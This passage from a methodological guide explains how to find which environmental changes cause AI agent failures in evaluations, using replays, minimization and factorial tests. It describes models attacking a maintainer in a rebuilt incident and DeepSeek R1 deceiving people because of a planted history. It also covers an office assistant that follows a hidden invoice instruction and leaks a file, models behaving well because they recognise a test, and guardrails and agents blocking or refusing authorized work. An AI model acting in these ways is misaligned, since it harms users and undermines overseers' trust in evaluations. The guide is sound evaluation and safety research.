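| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
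| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column shows why a low attack rate is not always reassuring. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning suggests it might have if attacking had been easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, which may have ended some attacks early.

GPT-6 Astra's attack rate is uncertain for a different reason. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than the earlier OpenAI models. But in 89% of runs, Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the difference in the two models' attack rates may therefore come from how they interpreted the environment. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, regardless of how Astra interpreted it.

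The newer Anthropic models recognized the test much more often than Mythos 5 did, both in their reasoning and when asked. Opus 5.5 never attacked in the rebuilt incident, and the investigators' reading of its transcripts suggests that awareness of being evaluated was part of the reason. They conclude that they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

Recognition would have to be extremely common to explain the whole improvement, though. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognizes a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5, in 60% of runs. It would have to recognize the test in 99.5% of runs to bring its overall rate down to 0.3%. The same calculation gives about 98% for Opus 5. The newer models could conceivably suspect a test that often without writing it down, but it seems more likely that they are also less inclined to attack. The two explanations can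 overlap, since training may teach a model to hold back in situations that resemble tests.

More runs of the same scenarios wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. The tester needs scenarios realistic enough that the newer models rarely suspect a test, or several versions of a scenario that differ in realism but pose the same temptation. If a newer model attacks more often as its suspicion falls, recognizing the test explains at least part of its good behavior.

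### A planted past

An edit can also change what an agent believes about its own earlier conduct. Aditya and Gerson investigated several scenarios in which models deceived, cheated or deliberately underperformed. They traced one case of deception by DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, to its tendency to stay consistent with its own previous behavior. The investigators had constructed that behavior as part of the scenario. None of the other models they studied reacted this way.

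Someone who knew only that R1 had deceived people might have looked for a hidden goal or a reaction to some incentive in the scenario. The planted history was part of every run, so removing the other features one at a time would not have revealed its role. The result for the other models shows that the same history doesn't push every model toward deception.

Any test that restarts from an invented or edited history carries this risk. Suppose a tester starts the office assistant from a history in which it has already assured a colleague that the supplier may receive the confidential file. If the assistant then sends the file, it may be following the hidden instruction or keeping to its own assurance. To separate the two, the tester can run one version that attributes the same assurance, word for word, to another employee, and another that leaves it out. If the leak rate drops when somebody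 else gives the assurance, the assistant's consistency with its own earlier statement is part of the cause, and the rate from the planted history poorly predicts how often the assistant would begin to misbehave on its own.

Similarly, in every arm of the rebuilt Mythos 5 incident, the summary described the attack on the maintainer as work the model had already begun, and the list of next steps included continuing it. The model may therefore have persisted partly because it was following its own plan. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 also attacked in most runs of the separate simulated scenarios, where the opening summary described failed attempts at the assigned challenge. An arm of the rebuilt incident that attributed the earlier attack to another agent would help show how much the model's own history mattered.

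### Influence and fault

An action may be legitimate even if a tester has isolated exactly what influenced it. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to send a contract to the company's auditor, and the assistant looks up the address in the shared contact list. The assistant has done nothing wrong, but it couldn't have sent the contract without the list, so the list passes the but-for test, just as the hidden instruction does in the leak.

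*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a security system overlooks this difference. Some guardrails, programs that check an agent's actions before they take effect, estimate how much a proposed action depends on the user's request and how much on outside text. They remove each source in turn and measure how much support the action loses. They treat heavy dependence on outside text as a sign of attack.

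The researchers built 24 cases in which a user authorizes an action, such as a payment to Alice. Each case has one version in which the user supplies a necessary detail, such as Alice's account number, and another in which a legitimate tool supplies it. The action is identical and equally authorized in both versions, but the causal score moved toward "attack" when the tool supplied the detail. This happened in all 24 cases with each of the two models used to compute the score.

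For comparison, the researchers changed the action so that it was no longer authorized, for example by paying somebody else. This also made the score look more like an attack on average, so the score contains some useful information. But the harmless change of source moved the score about twice as far, by 1.18 points against 0.53 with one model and 1.01 against 0.46 with the other. A threshold strict enough to flag no authorized actions caught only 12 of 48 unauthorized ones with the first model and 18 of 48 with the second. The researchers constructed these cases for the test, so the figures don't show how often guardrails make such mistakes in practice, but they do show that finding a strong causal effect can't replace judging whether an action was authorized.

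Blocking actions because outside text influenced them can also keep users from getting what they asked for. In a separate test of a guardrail called AttriGuard on 14 natural tasks, Ahad and colleagues looked at runs in which outside text conflicted with the user's request. In all nine runs where the guardrail blocked an authorized action, the user did not get the requested result. The guardrail also reduced unauthorized outcomes, from 17 of 70 runs without it to 2 of 70 with it.

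A tester therefore needs both the replays, which show what the action depended on, and a separate check of whether the user and the company allowed the action. The tester should write down what they allowed before looking at the results. A tester who only counted files leaving the company would mistake the auditor's contract for a leak and blame the contact list.

Permissions also distinguish B from C, which replays cannot do because both have the same causal role in the leak. When the permission tool timed out, the assistant had no approval, so sending the file anyway was its own error as well as a consequence of the broken tool. The old policy, however, did allow outside sharing. An assistant that relied on it was following a rule the company had failed to withdraw, so more of the fault lies with whoever maintains the documents, although the assistant was still wrong to follow instructions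 in an invoice.

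## Running a full investigation and reporting it

Fully explaining the office assistant's leak would take more than one of these methods. If they are used in the right order, each method reduces the work for the next.

### From the first failure to the last test

Before rerunning anything, the tester writes down the outcome check, the number of runs per condition, and a rule for reading the results. Here each condition gets 20 runs and counts as leaking if at least 10 of them leak. In the random version of the assistant, this rule misclassifies any one condition less than 1 time in 1,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every condition leaks at exactly its true rate, either 16 times in 20 runs or once in 20.

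| Stage | New conditions | Leaks in 20 runs | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure and run the clean control | All five on; none on | 16; 1 | 40 |
| Read transcripts and rank the changes | None | – | 0 |
| Remove each change in turn | A off; B, C, D or E off | 1; 16 each | 100 |
| Minimize | A and B; A alone; B alone | 16; 1; 1 | 60 |
| Exclude what was found and minimize again | A and C; C alone; A, D and E | 16; 1; 1 | 60 |
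| Factorial experiment on A, B and C | All eight combinations, with fresh runs | 16 in three; 1 in five | 160 |
| Neutral replacements | Two for A; one for D; one harmless edit | 1 each; 16; 16 | 80 |
| Total | | | 500 |

The single leak among the clean runs is worth investigating, because a test can contain faults that nobody injected. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in an airline customer-service benchmark. In nine of them, the expected answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. A similar conflict in the office assistant's files would act as a sixth change that the experiment doesn't switch on or off.

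Next, a person or an LLM judge reads some transcripts and ranks the changes, here in the order A, B, C, D, E. The ranking only decides what to test first. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats reading as a way to form hypotheses, which then need systematic analysis. Some of the transcripts should come from runs that didn't leak, because an office assistant that refuses to process invoices at all would pass the leak check without being any safer around hidden instructions. In the paper's example, models did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tasks partly because they were refusing to do them, and a search for typical refusal phrases missed some of the refusals.

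The removals point to A, and minimization finds the set {A, B}. The second search reuses two earlier results, that the file still leaks with B off and that it does not leak with A off. The tester therefore only has to find the other set, {A, C}, and confirm that the leak stops when both B and C are off.

The factorial experiment repeats six conditions that the tester has already run. The tester selected {A, B} and {A, C} because they leaked, so the search may overstate their leak rates, which makes fresh runs worthwhile. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), gives similar advice about tuning a test to bring out a model's abilities. It describes tuning and reporting on the same data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. In the fresh runs, the agent leaks the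 file in 48 of the 60 runs where A is present with B or C, and in 5 of the other 100.

Replacing the hidden instruction in the original setup with either the neutral paragraph about delivery times or the neutral request for a confirmation of receipt nearly eliminates the leak. The leak continues at the usual rate with the neutral note about the logs or with a different supplier name.

### Is the sequence worth it?

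Running all 32 combinations 20 times each takes 640 runs, not counting the neutral replacements. The comparable part of the sequence takes 420, a modest saving that depends on a good ranking. With the order A, D, E, B, C, the two searches need nine more conditions, which raises the 420 runs to 600.

Testing every combination is a reasonable choice when there are five changes and runs are cheap. It allows for the possibility that adding a change stops a leak, and eight runs per combination would take only 256 runs. The sequence needs far fewer runs for longer lists. If five more irrelevant changes were added to the end of the list, the sequence would take 560 runs before the neutral replacements, while running all 1,024 combinations 20 times would take 20,480.

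The next table compares the methods at 20 runs per condition, for the office assistant's five changes.

| Method | Question it answers | Runs | What it misses | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the failed and clean setups | Does the failure recur, and do the changes matter? | 40 | Which changes matter | Always, and first |
| Reading by a judge or a person | What looks suspicious? | 0 | What the agent would have done otherwise | To rank candidates, or when nobody can rerun the agent |
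| Removing one change at a time | Would this repair alone help? | 100, plus the original setup | Changes that can substitute for each other | When each change has its own possible repair |
| Delta debugging | Which smaller set is enough? | 60 to 200 | Other sufficient sets | Long lists, mostly of irrelevant changes |
| Excluding and minimizing again | What other sets are enough? | 60 to 100 | Sets hidden by a change that prevents the failure | Before recommending a repair |
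| Full factorial on three changes | How do these changes combine? | 160 | Effects of changes left out | After the search has shortened the list |
| Fractional factorial with eight combinations | Which changes matter on average? | 160 | Interactions, which can look like main effects | Screening when runs are expensive |
| Random assignment | How much does each of many factors matter? | Depends on the precision needed | Interactions left out of the model | Factors with many versions, or rare failures |
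| Neutral replacement | Which feature of the change matters? | 20 per replacement | Features that no replacement isolates | When the report gives a reason for the behavior |

### When runs are expensive

When runs are expensive, it makes sense to stop testing each condition as soon as the answer is clear. Suppose the tester only wants to know whether a condition leaks at about 80% or about 5%. Each leak multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by 16 (0.80/0.05), and each clean run divides them by 4.75 (0.95/0.20). If the tester starts with even odds and stops at 100 to 1 either way, two leaks or three clean runs in a row are enough. The average is three or four runs per condition, so the 13 conditions tested before the factorial experiment would take about 45 runs instead of 260.

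This method avoids the problem of adding runs until a result looks convincing, because the tester sets the stopping rule in advance. But it considers only two rates. If removing a change lowers the leak rate from 80% to 40%, the tester will still conclude that the rate is either 80% or 5%. The factorial experiment should therefore keep its full 20 runs per condition.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a more general tool, optstop, which stops testing when an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In AISI's tests on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, it avoided 57% to 97% of the planned runs. AISI notes that the reduction may be smaller for leaner designs, which most agent investigations will have. The tool requires tasks to be run in random order and records every decision to stop.

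### When failures are rare

The yes-or-no tests in the middle of the sequence are nearly useless when failures are rare. In AISI's cybersecurity challenge, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, 20 reruns of the failing setup have an 18% chance of producing no unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took them in 9 of its 43 runs, but even at that higher rate, a tester would need about 190 runs per arm to detect a change that halves it.

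After reproducing the failure, it is usually better to vary all the changes at random straight away, because every run then contributes to every estimate. If the tester already knows that the failure needs one particular change, that change should stay on in every run. For the office assistant, keeping A on doubles B's average effect, from about 19 percentage points to 37.5, and reduces the runs needed to detect it from about 97 per arm to 23. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop requires more data before stopping, since a single rare event may be what the tester is looking for.

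### When the environment or the model is gone

Nobody can responsibly repeat an attack on a real software maintainer, so the tester has to reproduce the failure in a simulation. The tester first reads the record of the original run, because the simulation can rebuild only what the record contains. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* advises companies to keep trajectories, indexed by task, date and outcome, at least until the agent's rollout is complete. The tester then builds the simulation and checks that the failure recurs with all the environmental changes in place. If it doesn't, removing changes from the simulation can't explain the original failure.

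The simulation may also work better for some models than for others. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the rebuilt Mythos 5 incident because it reasoned so often about being in a simulation, but they published its results in an appendix. Reporting such results separately is better than leaving them out without saying so or averaging them with the other models' results.

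Once the hosting company has withdrawn a model, testers can run replays only on its successor. If the successor doesn't leak, they learn little about why the old model did. A tester who has advance notice of the withdrawal should first run the setup with everything on, the clean setup, and the setup with only the leading suspect removed, then the combinations needed to choose a repair. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) recommends archiving model weights where possible, recording the endpoint and access dates for hosted models, and stating what can no longer be reproduced.

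### What others need to repeat the work

Reporting standards are still new. NIST, the US standards agency, says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge." In its guide, the International Network asks evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and any judge, and to record the model version, provider, code version and settings. The guide does not cover agent tests or tests of a model's tendencies, although the Network expects many of the guide's practices to apply to agents.

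Some proposed reporting minimums omit information needed to attribute a failure to an environmental change. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) flags an agent result as hard to reproduce if it is reported without the temperature, output limit, harness, evaluation plan or evaluation limits. A report on the office assistant could include all five and still omit the text of the hidden instruction. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) proposes stricter requirements, including the exact versions of the environment and tasks and logs detailed enough to replay failures and attribute them. Such logs are necessary, but someone still has to replay the failures to identify an environmental cause.

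A report on the office assistant would need at least the following:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model and harness | Exact versions, provider, access dates, settings, and which safeguards were on |
| Environment state | Copies of the mailbox, files and tools, how the tester reset them, and a replay certificate for any restart partway through |
| Changes | Full text or code of A to E and every replacement, with the number of runs in which each reached the agent |
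| Outcome rule | The file, recipients and sending methods that count as a leak, and how refusals and crashes count |
| Runs | Leaks and total runs for every condition, including excluded runs and the reasons |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for the leak rates and for the differences between them |
| Plan | The dated analysis plan and every departure from it |
| Minimal cases | {A, B} and {A, C}, with transcripts of leaking and clean runs |
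| Failed reproductions | Dates, providers, models and wordings for which the leak did not recur |

The full text of each change matters because small details can reveal that a scenario is a test. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests in which error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark". If the timeout message in B had the same flaw, switching B on would also show the assistant that it was in a test, and readers couldn't learn this from a summary such as "the tool times out".

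A report should classify outcomes in enough detail for readers to apply a different outcome rule. Järviniemi and colleagues sorted the runs of the rebuilt incident into five kinds of behavior before reducing them to attack or no attack, and they counted preparing an attack as attacking. A reader who disagrees with that choice can use the five categories instead.

Preregistration, or fixing the analysis in advance, is harder when each result determines the next test. The tester can still fix the outcome rule, the number of runs, the order of the list, the threshold for calling a condition leaky, and the final factorial analysis. The International Network considers preregistration best practice and says it includes a draft of the report, written and approved before testers get access to the model. *EnvOS* (2026), an audit of agents that operate computers, similarly uses interpretation templates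 written in advance. For the office assistant, one template might be: "If removing B leaves the leak rate unchanged, we will say that repairing B alone did not help. We will not say that B had no effect." *EnvOS* also has an independent scorer for every model run and a full table of defects, and it bases no claims about models on the test's development history.

Publishing every transcript may expose private data or let future models train on the test. Kirgis and colleagues suggest redacting transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access. AISI and Anthropic did this after the July incident, letting a few researchers at each organization read the complete transcripts and a larger group read redacted ones. AISI is also giving METR access for its review.

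### Two statements about the same leak

A tester who had run the removals and little else might write:

> The hidden instruction caused the leak. The permission timeout, the outdated policy and the note about the logs did not contribute. Blocking hidden instructions will make the assistant safe.

The first sentence is defensible. The second says three changes were irrelevant because their leak rates were unchanged, but the timeout and the policy were relevant. The third generalizes from one instruction in one invoice to all hidden instructions, and from one kind of leak to safety in general.

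The complete investigation supports a longer statement:

> With all five changes present, this version of the assistant sent the confidential file outside the company in 16 of 20 runs (95% interval 58% to 92%). With none present, it did so in 1 of 20 (1% to 24%). Removing the hidden instruction reduced the leaks to 1 in 20, a drop of 75 percentage points (46 to 88). Repairing only the permission tool or only the policy left them at 16 in 20, while repairing both reduced them to 1 in 20. In new runs that varied only these three changes, the file leaked in 48 of 60 runs (68% to 88%) when the instruction was present with at least one of the other two, and in 5 of 100 (2% to 11%) otherwise. We found no effect from removing the email thread or the note about the logs, but for each we could have missed a change of up to about 25 points. We tested one hidden instruction, one file and one task.

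The 25-point margin of error comes from comparing 16 leaks in 20 runs with another 16 in 20. If the company needs to know whether the note about the logs raises the leak rate from 70% to 80%, the tester will need about 300 runs with the note and 300 without it, more than the whole investigation has taken so far.
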